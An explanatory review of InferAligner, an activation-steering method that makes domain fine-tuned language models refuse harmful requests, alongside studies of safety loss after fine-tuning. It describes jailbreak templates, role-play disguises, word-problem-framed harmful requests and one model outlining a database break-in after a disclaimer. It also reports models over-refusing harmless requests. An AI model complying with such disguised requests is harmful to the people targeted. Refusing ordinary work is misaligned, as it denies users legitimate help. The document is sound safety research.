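# InferAligner and the loss of safety when language models are fine-tuned

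## What happens to a model's safety when it is fine-tuned?

InferAligner is a method for making a specialised language model refuse harmful requests without retraining it. While the model is producing an answer, the method changes its activations, the numbers a neural network computes layer by layer as it processes text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University described the method in *InferAligner* (2024) and tested it mainly on models for finance, medicine and mathematics.

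Specialised models of this sort are trained in several rounds. First, a developer trains a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't yet been trained to refuse anything. A second round, using example conversations and human ratings of answers, produces an aligned model, which has learned to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The main aligned model here is Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta built from its base model Llama-2-7B. Domain fine-tuning is a further round of training on data from one field, such as medical exam questions, to make the model better at that field's tasks.

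A developer can fine-tune either an aligned model or a base model for a domain. An aligned model may refuse less after fine-tuning, and this drop is called "safety loss". A base model has no trained refusals to lose, and InferAligner's finance, medicine and mathematics models all started from a base model.

"Safety" also has a narrow meaning in this literature. Wang and colleagues study harmlessness, which in their paper means not giving harmful answers to harmful requests. A medical model that told honest patients the wrong dose could still get a perfect score. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The "attack" can be as simple as typing the request. Researchers differ in how they decide which answers are harmful. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, while others search each answer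 for phrases like "I cannot" and count any answer without one as a successful attack.

### The 2023 experiment

Nearly all later papers on safety loss build on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned two aligned models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on datasets with nothing malicious in them. Alpaca contains about 50,000 instructions with answers, and Dolly contains 14,624 records written by Databricks employees. LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of conversations about images, was used only for Llama. The team first removed examples that looked safety-related from Alpaca (1,902) and Dolly (387), so that the models would not learn refusals from the data.

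They then gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, with 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" counts only the answers that scored 5, so it is similar to the attack success rate but stricter.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
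| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The loss is real but far from total. Llama's average score after Alpaca was 1.79 out of 5, so most of its answers were still fairly harmless. The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama's rate from 0% to only 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, when a keyword search replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data did much more damage to both models.

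All three datasets are general instruction data. None is about finance, medicine or mathematics, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about the effects of domain fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations and do not try to decide between them. The first is forgetting, in which the model loses some of its safety training as its weights change to fit new data. The second is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A dataset in which the model always does what the user asks trains it to comply, even though safety training had taught it to refuse some requests.

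Some benign training examples push a model's weights against its safety training more than others do. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested whether choosing the examples that conflict least would keep a model safe, using sets of 100 benign examples on aligned models that had an attack success rate of 0% beforehand. The low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones, but attack success still ended up above 52% in every condition. The conflict therefore seems to make the damage worse, but ordinary drift in the weights is enough to cause it, which favours an explanation something like forgetting.

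Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. Qi and colleagues got the 16.1% in the table with the officially recommended learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. Cutting the batch size to 16 raised the figure to 23.6%. Also raising the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵ brought it to 46.4%, nearly three times the original figure with the same model and data. More passes through the data did not increase the harm. The figure was 13.0% after five epochs, perhaps because an overfitted model is also worse at answering harmful requests. LoRA, a popular technique that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, offered no protection, with a figure of 25.2% at its own recommended settings.

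Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, push this point much further. They systematically tested Llama models fine-tuned on Alpaca, Dolly and a third instruction dataset, ORCA, and blame many of the safety problems on poor optimisation choices rather than an inherent trade-off. Better training settings reduced harmful answers without hurting usefulness, as did keeping a running average of the weights, which makes training steadier. These results are a good objection to the idea that fine-tuning inevitably reduces safety, but they do less to address the practical worry, since Qi and colleagues got their 16.1% by following Meta's own recipe. A developer who uses the default settings and never checks the model's safety will presumably still lose some of it.

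### Newer models

Newer aligned models have not proved sturdier. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the aligned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B after LoRA fine-tuning on each of twelve benign datasets. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, the 330-request set from Qi and colleagues' work. Averaged over the twelve datasets, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.0% to 22.4% on BeaverTails, from 0.2% to 23.3% on AdvBench and from 4.0% to 22.2% on HEx-PHI. Qwen's rose from 3.6% to 19.2%, from 0.6% to 18.6% and from 4.7% to 30.8% on the same three sets.

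The results behind the averages vary widely between fine-tuning datasets. Llama gave harmful answers to 85.6% of the AdvBench requests after fine-tuning on OpenHermes, a general instruction dataset, but to only 0.8% after fine-tuning on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. Fine-tuning on competition mathematics also did little harm. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.0% to 8.6% on BeaverTails and from 4.0% to 6.0% on HEx-PHI, while Qwen's fell from 0.6% to zero on AdvBench. I would not rely heavily on any single figure, though.

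For ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama's harmful rate is 41.7% in the paper's main results but 8.6% in a later table.

Papers disagree about how fine-tuning on mathematics affects safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, though less than after fine-tuning on harmful data. *HyperSafe* used different models and problems, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The kind of training may matter too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon paper, concludes that safety guardrails stay in place under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code.

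Those models were fine-tuned in the laboratory. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models that other people had already fine-tuned and put on the public hub Hugging Face. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points below Meta's aligned version, while four descendants of Qwen3-1.7B scored on average 0.7 points above the aligned version of Qwen. The Llama group includes Meta's base model, which scored 17.5 points lower because it had never been aligned. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The sample also includes some deliberately unsafe models. One Llama whose makers had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so the scale may be rather insensitive to differences in safety.

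A model can score better on safety by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. One of the Qwen models, fine-tuned to call software tools, scored 18.5 points safer than the original but 29.7 points worse on a separate scale for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### Finance, medicine and law

The most direct before-and-after test of domain fine-tuning found fairly little loss of safety. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on healthcare, legal and financial data, using three random seeds for each combination. The models were then given 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attack success rates with ordinary training data were as follows.

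| Model | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The average rise for these two models was 3.3 percentage points when further runs on deliberately distorted training data are included. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall.

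The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2% of the time after fine-tuning on legal data. That figure was too high because the keyword search looked for refusals with straight apostrophes, while the model wrote "I can't" with curly ones. Correcting the search lowered the figure to 10.2%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, reports that small and seemingly irrelevant changes to the fine-tuning set-up can also shift safety results considerably. Differences of a few points between papers therefore probably mean very little.

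Results for published medical models are mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. Safety fell in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe families and improved in UltraMedical, while in MedGemma the effect depended on model size. *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark of harmful requests in finance, medicine and law, found that several law and finance models were among the least safe it tested. It did not compare them with the general models they came from, so its results don't show whether they became less safe or were already unsafe.

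General tests may also miss a specialised model's weakest area. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested public medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. All three had an attack success rate of zero on 100 plain requests from AdvBench, which was also the source of Wang and colleagues' harmful requests. On harmful requests from their own fields, the rates were 28.8% for the medical model, 17.0% for the legal one and 8.5% for the financial one. A financial version of Google's Gemma-2-9B did much worse, at 21% on the plain requests and 71.8% on the financial ones. These figures cover only the fine-tuned models, and the originals may have been weak on such questions too.

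Chhabra and colleagues also examined the medical Llama's internal activations. Earlier research had found that refusal in aligned models depends heavily on a single direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After medical fine-tuning, the activations for the two kinds of request were closer together, and the layer they studied added roughly a quarter less along that direction in response to harmful requests. In this model, at least, fine-tuning had weakened the refusal signal but not eliminated it.

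## Which safety problem did InferAligner address?

Unlike Chhabra and colleagues' medical Llama, InferAligner's main models had no safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether their method could add safety to models that never had it, but not whether it could restore safety lost through fine-tuning.

### The paper and its authors

The team posted a preprint in January 2024 and presented a revised version at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in November 2024. The preprint has eight authors, and the EMNLP version adds a ninth, Mozhi Zhang. All work at Fudan University's School of Computer Science, and Xipeng Qiu is the corresponding author. The revision added experiments on Llama 3 and a comparison with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The attack success rates below are the same in both versions.

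Before InferAligner, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *SeqXGPT*, a detector that identifies which sentences in a document came from a language model, using the probabilities that four open models assign to each word. All six of them are also authors of the InferAligner paper. The name Pengyu Wang is common, though, and an online author page under that name lists both papers alongside work on Chinese journalism that shares no other author with them.

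### Two ways to build a specialist

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat for each of their three fields, which gave them three "base-built" and three "chat-built" specialists.

The finance data came from the FinGPT project's instruction datasets, with tasks such as answering financial questions and identifying relations in financial text. It was combined with 10,000 general conversations from UltraChat, which were generated with ChatGPT, so that the model could still hold a conversation. The medical data came from MEDQA, a set of exam questions about patient cases. The mathematics data consisted of GSM8K word problems with full worked solutions, so that the model would learn the reasoning as well as the answers. The medical and mathematics data were also combined with an equivalent amount of UltraChat conversation. None of this data was intended to teach the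 models to refuse requests.

The plain harmful requests came from AdvBench. Wang and colleagues used 64 of its 520 instructions to build their method and tested the models on the other 456. These are the attack success rates without InferAligner.

| Starting model | Finance | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 38.4% | 31.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (aligned) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

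The models built from base models each gave between 144 and 175 harmful answers, and these were the models InferAligner had to make safe. Those built from chat models each gave between one and three.

A rate of 38.4% may look low for a model with no safety training, partly because of how the answers were judged. Wang and colleagues told the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to pass any answer that was gibberish, merely repeated the request, or described the subject without giving specific instructions. A model could therefore do fairly well because it lacked the ability to give a useful answer.

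Some models built on base models also used the language of a refusal but still answered the harmful request. In an example from the EMNLP version, a mathematics model built on the Llama 3 base model begins with a disclaimer about illegal activity and then outlines how to break into a government database. The UltraChat conversations are a likely source of the disclaimer, since ChatGPT often wrote similar ones, but it could also have come from Llama 3's original training text.

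The paper gives no attack success rates for the two starting models before domain fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether training in finance or medicine made the base-built models more or less harmful. The omission matters much less for the chat-built models. Their rates rose by at most 0.7 percentage points, because an attack success rate can't start below zero.

Wang and colleagues describe the result similarly, writing in the preprint that models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-chat "largely inherit its harmlessness". They call such models an effective and widely used baseline, meaning an existing approach that a new method has to beat. A diagram in the EMNLP version presents fine-tuning an aligned model as one of the two most common ways to align a specialist model during training. Wang and colleagues therefore treat it as a rival solution to the safety problem. They object that it somewhat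 reduces accuracy in medicine and mathematics and that a few jailbreaks still succeed.

### What the authors took from the work on safety loss

In the introductions to both versions, Wang and colleagues argue that specialised models need alignment before anyone can use them in practice, and that alignment through training is complicated and expensive. Neither introduction includes a warning that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety.

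The preprint cites Qi and colleagues only once, for a different point, when it describes another baseline, a base model fine-tuned on domain data plus 100 harmful requests with safe answers. Wang and colleagues credit Qi's team and a 2023 paper by Federico Bianchi and colleagues with the finding that 100 such examples can greatly improve safety. The EMNLP version credits only Bianchi's team and no longer lists Qi's paper in its references.

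Qi's paper supports that claim only loosely. Its experiment with 100 safe examples used a GPT-3.5 Turbo model fine-tuned on 100 deliberately harmful ones, and the safe examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the team fine-tuned the same model on the harmless Alpaca data, 250 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. The model did not return to its original level of safety in any of these cases.

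Bianchi's team, by contrast, added safety examples when they trained the first Llama model, which started with no alignment. That is much closer to what Wang and colleagues were doing, so the citation they kept is the better fit.

### Why do the two papers disagree?

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues' Llama gave fully harmful answers to 16.1% of requests, compared with at most 0.7% for the specialist models Wang and colleagues built from the chat model. Both teams started from the same aligned model and used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Wang's team trained for two epochs and Qi's for one, but extra epochs did not increase the harm in Qi's experiments. The teams also used different training data, test requests and judges. Neither team varied these one at a time, so any explanation for the gap has to be inferred.

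Much of the gap probably comes from the test requests, since AdvBench seems to be an easier test. Qi's Alpaca-trained Llama reached only 5.2% on it, and the switch to a keyword search as the judge is unlikely to explain the drop. When Qi and colleagues applied both judges to the same answers from an Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, the keyword search gave the higher rate, 44.6% against 31.8%.

The best evidence on the training data comes from Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, on the medical conversations of ChatDoctor and on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They tested the models on AdvBench and on their own DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from four categories that fine-tuned models tend to handle badly. GPT-4 judged the answers and, as in Qi's work, only those with the top harmfulness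 score counted.

| Fine-tuning data | AdvBench before | AdvBench after | DirectHarm4 before | DirectHarm4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.19% | 0.26% | 2.75% | 11.00% |
| ChatDoctor (medicine) | 0.00% | 1.15% | 4.50% | 3.05% |
| OpenOrca (general) | 0.19% | 2.12% | 2.75% | 36.25% |

The mathematics row is the most useful here because it involves the same aligned model and word problems as Wang and colleagues' chat-built mathematics model. The attack success rate barely changed on AdvBench, which agrees well with Wang and colleagues' 0.7%, but it quadrupled on the harder requests. Lyu and colleagues conclude that AdvBench can underestimate the damage from fine-tuning, and it may well have done so for the chat-built mathematics model.

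The medical result is more reassuring because the rate on the harder requests did not rise. General instruction data did by far the most damage, although the OpenOrca figures come from a single run. Qi's team may therefore have found a large loss because they combined general data with hard requests, while Wang and colleagues used mostly specialised tasks and easy requests. The UltraChat conversations complicate this explanation because they are also general data and made up a substantial part of Wang and colleagues' training mix.

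Safety also depends on the prompt template, the fixed text that chat software wraps around each request before passing it to the model. The figures in the table come from a minimal chat template. When Lyu and colleagues trained and tested the mathematics model with the template that Qi's team had used, the rate on DirectHarm4 rose from 4.75% to 46.42%, and the rate on AdvBench from zero to 4.55%. Their mathematics training was also harsher than either of the other teams', with six epochs and a learning rate five times as high, so these numbers don't reliably show exactly how much safety another model would lose.

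A specialist model may also be weakest on harmful requests that look like its training data. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write 100 requests that begin like school word problems and end by asking for something harmful. With the minimal template, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the attack success rate on these requests from 4% to 22%. AdvBench contains only direct requests, so a test built on it would miss this kind of weakness.

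### Lost safety or missing safety?

It is still reasonable to treat InferAligner as an answer to safety loss, because a developer with an unsafe medical model mostly wants it to stop giving harmful answers and cares less about how it became unsafe. InferAligner needs the unsafe model and, ideally, an aligned model built on the same base. Wang and colleagues argue in the preprint that it is fairly practical to assume such an aligned model exists, because the makers of Llama 2, Qwen, InternLM and ChatGLM all released aligned versions alongside their base models. A developer who has made an open aligned model less safe by fine-tuning it is in an even better position, since the original is still available.

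The preprint's definitions also allow this reading. It defines a target model as one that is "poorly aligned or unaligned", and an aligned model that has lost much of its safety would count as poorly aligned. Its definition of a base model is also looser than the one used here, because it covers pre-trained models that developers can reach through a company's fine-tuning service. The introduction mentions OpenAI's service, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo model that Qi's team fine-tuned there was already aligned.

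The experiments cover fewer cases than the definitions. The three main specialists and the additional Llama 3, Qwen and InternLM specialists all started from base models. The authors also tested LLaVA, which answers questions about images and whose language component descends from Llama 2. They attribute its high attack success rate mainly to its never having had alignment training.

The specialists built from chat models appear in the results table with the others, but the authors report no test of InferAligner on them. These models gave no more than three harmful answers in 456, so there was little to repair. A proper test would need an aligned model that had clearly become less safe after fine-tuning, such as Qi's Alpaca-trained Llama. The experimenter would measure its safety before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and again with InferAligner switched on.

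InferAligner could plausibly work better or worse on an aligned model damaged by fine-tuning than on the models built from base models. It steers a model only after detecting a harmful request from that model's own activations. Chhabra and colleagues' results with a medical Llama suggest that fine-tuning can blur that signal, which could make detection less reliable. But a damaged aligned model usually still refuses most harmful requests, so it might need only slight steering.

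## Why did the authors act at inference time, and how does the method work?

A developer can make a specialist model safer by training it further or by intervening while it answers. Wang and colleagues chose the second approach, which they call "inference-time alignment" because inference is the stage at which a trained model produces its answers.

### The case against more training

Companies often align a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and the company trains a "reward model" to predict their preferences, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but still needs a large collection of preferences. Wang and colleagues object that such methods are costly and complex, and that they need a varied, representative set of examples.

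Their other objections come from their own tests. Several of the models they trained for safety refused nearly all plain harmful requests but still answered a fair number of jailbreaks, which disguise such requests, for instance as role play. The authors attribute this to the training examples, presumably because a modest set can't cover every disguise. Safety training also lowered accuracy in medicine and mathematics, a loss known as the "alignment tax".

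Cost is a fair objection to reinforcement learning but a weak one to safety data mixing, in which the developer adds harmful requests with safe answers to the fine-tuning data. Anyone building a medical model is already paying for a training run, and the mixed models that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison needed only 100 extra examples, with answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their case against mixing therefore has to depend on how well mixing works.

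### Does mixing in safe examples work?

When Qi and colleagues mixed safe examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 500 examples worked slightly better than 250 or 1,000.

| Safe examples added | Harmfulness rate | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 2.47 |
| 250 | 21.8% | 2.00 |
| 500 | 19.7% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.99 |

The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so even the best mixture undid a little under half the damage. The slight rise at 1,000 examples is about eight answers and may be noise, but doubling the safe data clearly didn't help. Qi and colleagues expected this shortfall because they were trying to use simple imitation of refusals to replace the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used to align the original model.

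Later results are more encouraging. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model on 20,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on disguised harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 50.7% with 50 random safe examples to 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000. With 150 examples, the rate was 27.4% for a random selection and 20.4% for a selection made up only of refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the types of harm. Too many safe examples made the model refuse harmless requests, and the team notes that good safety data is expensive to collect.

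Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found that mixing randomly chosen safety examples into the training data gave very inconsistent results and sometimes made a model less safe. Their method favours examples where the model's own answer is furthest from a refusal, as measured by its internal activations. When they added safety examples equal to 1% of the training data, the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over seven tasks was 59.2% with random examples and 13.7% with examples chosen by their method. Mixing also adds no computation at inference time, as they point out, while InferAligner adds a little.

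So mixing can work much better than the GPT-3.5 result suggests, but somebody has to select the examples carefully. This partly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that representative data is needed, though the amount needed may be small.

### Skill from training, safety at inference

InferAligner's central idea is to "decouple" harmlessness from helpfulness. During training, the developer tries only to make the model good at finance, medicine or mathematics. The method adds safety at inference time, by changing the model's activations only when a request looks harmful. If it recognises harmless requests correctly, it does not change the answers to them, so there should be no alignment tax.

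Wang and colleagues had reason to think this would work because earlier research had suggested that alignment mostly teaches a model the style of an AI assistant and leaves its internal grasp of concepts unchanged. If so, an unaligned model can already tell a harmful request from a harmless one and only needs to be steered towards refusing the harmful one.

A drawback of decoupling is that the safety mechanism is in the software that runs the model, so anyone who publishes only the weights publishes an unsafe model.

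Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, question whether skill and safety can be separated so cleanly. They argue that a specialist model's ability to recognise harm depends on the same expertise as its ordinary work. A general model may fail to detect, for example, that a recommended drug is dangerous for a particular patient. This objection applies less to InferAligner than it first appears, because the method uses the specialist's own activations to identify harmful requests and takes only the push towards refusal from the general model.

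Wang and colleagues considered other ways to act at inference time. The simplest is a safety prompt, an instruction placed around the user's request that tells the model to avoid harmful content. They found these prompts convenient but weak, and long ones also slow the model down. *ALIGNBEAM*, which describes a rival method, makes the stronger claim that base models ignore safety prompts. A developer can also have a second model check the answer as it is generated, using either a verifier that judges each step or a reward model that scores each token (a word or piece of a word). Wang and colleagues rejected this approach because training the second model can take as much data and computing power as aligning the original one.

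### Extracting the vectors

Llama-2-7B passes every token through 32 layers in turn. Each layer outputs a list of 4,096 numbers for the token, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. This list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Directions in that space often correspond to a meaningful property, such as whether a request is harmful.

To find that direction, Wang and colleagues took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They put each into the model's chat template and recorded the activations of the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole prompt, because each token is processed using only itself and those before it. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

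v′ₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ aₗ(Pᵢ⁻) − (1/N) Σⱼ aₗ(Pⱼ⁺)

Here aₗ(P) is the last token's activations at layer l for prompt P, the Pᵢ⁻ are the harmful prompts, the Pⱼ⁺ are the harmless ones, and N is 64. Dividing the result by its own length gives a vector of length 1, which keeps only the direction:

vₗ = v′ₗ / ‖v′ₗ‖

They did this for both models. They used the target model's vector, sₗ, to detect harmful requests and the aligned model's vector, ŝₗ, as the safety steering vector. More elaborate extraction methods produced almost the same vectors, with similarities above 99.8%, so they kept the simplest method.

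### The gate and the shift

The guidance gate decides whether to steer. It measures how far the prompt's activations lie along the target model's harmful direction and adds a bias, bₗ:

gₗ = 1 if aₗ(P)·sₗ + bₗ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the "projection" of the activations onto the vector. The bias is minus the average projection of the 128 prompts, so the gate opens for any request whose projection is above that average. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues note that a developer who wants an extremely harmless model can raise the bias. The gate would then open for more requests, presumably including more that are harmless.

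If the gate is open, the method adds the safety steering vector at every token position:

xₗ = x′ₗ + α·gₗ·ŝₗ

The original activations are x′ₗ, and the new ones are xₗ. Because ŝₗ has length 1, the strength α is the size of the shift. When the gate is closed, the last term is zero.

The added vector points from harmless towards harmful, yet it makes the model safer. This is probably because an aligned model has learned to refuse whatever it recognises as harmful, so its "harmful" direction also leads to a refusal. The experiments fit this explanation, since the answers became safer as Wang and colleagues raised α and more harmful when they subtracted the vector instead.

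They steered layers 12 to 23 in models with 7 billion parameters and layers 16 to 31 in those with 13 billion, choosing layers that separated the two kinds of request well in both models. They set α to 4 for every model except InternLM. InternLM needed 8, which they attribute to the relatively poor alignment of its chat version.

The two versions of the paper give different accounts of how the team chose α. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues write that they used 40 instructions from the harmful test set, which would mean they tuned on part of the test set. In the EMNLP version, they describe trying six values on the 128 extraction prompts. Since α is one number and the same value suited nearly every model, the difference probably matters little.

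Because the gate limits steering to harmful requests, a developer can steer at full strength without affecting other requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that directly adding a refusal vector stopped every malicious prompt in most of its tests, and suggests that other steering methods did worse because they steered more weakly to preserve usefulness.

The method then depends on the gate classifying requests correctly. At layer 12 of a specialist Llama model, it classified every test prompt correctly. That test was fairly easy, though, because AdvBench consists of commands and TruthfulQA of questions, so a gate could do well partly by telling the two apart. The gate also checks only the request, so it can't detect when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. CREST, the method that Gan and colleagues propose, checks the first few tokens of the specialist's answer instead.

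### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has only two activations per token instead of 4,096. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose harmful prompts average (5, 4) in the target model and harmless ones average (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the detection vector s = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects onto s at 0.6×5 + 0.8×4 = 6.2, and the harmless one at 1.2. Their midpoint is 3.7, so the bias b is −3.7. Suppose also that the aligned model's steering vector ŝ is (0.8, 0.6) and that α is 4.

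A user asks a medical model about the symptoms of anaemia, and the last token's activations are (1, 2). The gate computes 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 − 3.7 = −1.5. Because this is below zero, g = 0, the activations remain (1, 2), and the model answers as it would without InferAligner.

Another user asks how to poison somebody without being caught, which produces the activations (5, 3). The gate computes 0.6×5 + 0.8×3 − 3.7 = 1.7, so g = 1. The shift is 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4), and the new activations are (8.2, 5.4). Every other token, including each token of the answer as the model writes it, receives the same shift at this layer. The other steered layers apply their own vectors in the same way.

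### Which models can supply the steering vector?

Wang and colleagues tried steering the target model with its own vector, which would be simpler because the model already has one for detecting harm. Adding this vector seemed to make the model less safe. In the preprint, they also tried subtracting it. The attack success rate fell, but largely because the answers became vague or irrelevant, and the answers scored only 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5 for safety.

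They conclude that these specialists can recognise a harmful request but have never learned to refuse one. The result is good evidence that the vector has to come from an aligned model, at least when the target began as a base model. An aligned model that lost some of its safety in fine-tuning might do better with its own vector, but the experiment did not cover that case.

The aligned model doesn't need to be sophisticated. Wang and colleagues trained their own, SafeLIMA, on 100 safety examples and 1,000 examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions and answers. Vectors from SafeLIMA also steered the specialist models to safe responses. The researchers suggest that averaging over many prompts picks out what harmful requests have in common, and that a larger α can make up for a weaker vector.

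Vectors from Llama-2-chat even worked on LLaVA, although its makers had trained its Llama 2-based language component further on images and text. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 harmful instructions that make sense only with a picture, covering ten kinds of harm such as fraud and illegal weapons. With InferAligner, both sizes of LLaVA refused all of them. The authors infer that the directions behind refusal don't change easily with further training, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to repair a fine-tuned model.

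The test shows less about whether LLaVA stayed useful. All 100 instructions were harmful, and the published LLaVA results cover only safety and speed, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. The authors also say LLaVA identifies what is harmful in each request, but their printed example is rather vague. A user asks how to teach young children to use the objects in a picture, which apparently shows a gun. The steered model refuses on ethical grounds but never mentions a weapon.

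### Is it really cheap?

Running InferAligner takes very little computation. A developer passes 128 prompts through two models once, saves the vectors, and no longer needs the aligned model. Each request then requires only some simple arithmetic. Wang and colleagues measured almost no change in LLaVA's answering time.

InferAligner's main expense comes before inference, because somebody must already have trained a compatible aligned model. Meta put Llama-2-7B-chat through several rounds of training, including the reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues consider too cumbersome for ordinary developers. InferAligner saves those developers the expense by letting them reuse Meta's work. SafeLIMA, a much cheaper aligned model, also works, but a developer who can train it could also mix its 100 safe examples into the specialist's own training data. A better reason to train SafeLIMA is that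 one such model could serve many specialists built on the same base.

For developers who have no aligned model, Wang and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the system return a fixed refusal when the gate opens. They say this has a similar effect, and they prefer steering mainly because the model then explains why it is refusing. If they are right, the gate provides most of the safety, and the steering vector mostly makes the refusals more informative.

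InferAligner's vector must have as many numbers as the target model's activations, and the layers of the aligned and target models must correspond, so Gan and colleagues conclude that the method works only within one model family. CREST avoids this restriction by using 100 prompts to learn a translation between the two models' activations. However, the aligned model has to stay available because CREST calls it up to twice per request, and answers take about 1.3 times as long. *ExpertSteer* (2025) solves the same problem with auto-encoders, small networks that convert activations from one size to another.

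A compatible aligned model may also be a poor guide. In an earlier paper, *To Intervene or Not* (2026), Gan, Li and Luo criticise InferAligner and similar methods for having no way to check whether the guidance is reliable. They tested nine models on six benchmarks and found that some pairings made the guided model perform worse than it did alone. Those tests used Nudging, a method that replaces individual tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about steering vectors. But InternLM needed double-strength steering, which suggests that the quality of the guide matters for InferAligner too.

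Finally, the operator must be able to read and change activations while the model is running. *ALIGNBEAM* objects to retraining because retraining requires weights, data and compute. InferAligner needs far less data and compute, but it still requires the weights. When customers fine-tune a model through a company's online service, as Qi and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the company keeps the weights, so only the company could apply the method.

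Even with open weights, InferAligner may be hard to run on the usual software. Gan and colleagues had to run CREST, which also changes activations, on Hugging Face's standard generation code, while the rival methods in their tests ran on vLLM, a program for serving models quickly. They judged that moving either kind of method to the other system would amount to rewriting it. A company that already serves its medical model through vLLM would probably face similar work before it could use InferAligner.

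## Does it keep both safety and task performance?

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, InferAligner stopped almost every harmful answer and left the accuracy of all three specialist models unchanged. The team measured safety on the 456 plain AdvBench requests and on 500 jailbreaks, made by inserting 50 of those requests into each of ten jailbreak templates. They measured task performance on three public finance tasks and on the MEDQA and GSM8K test questions.

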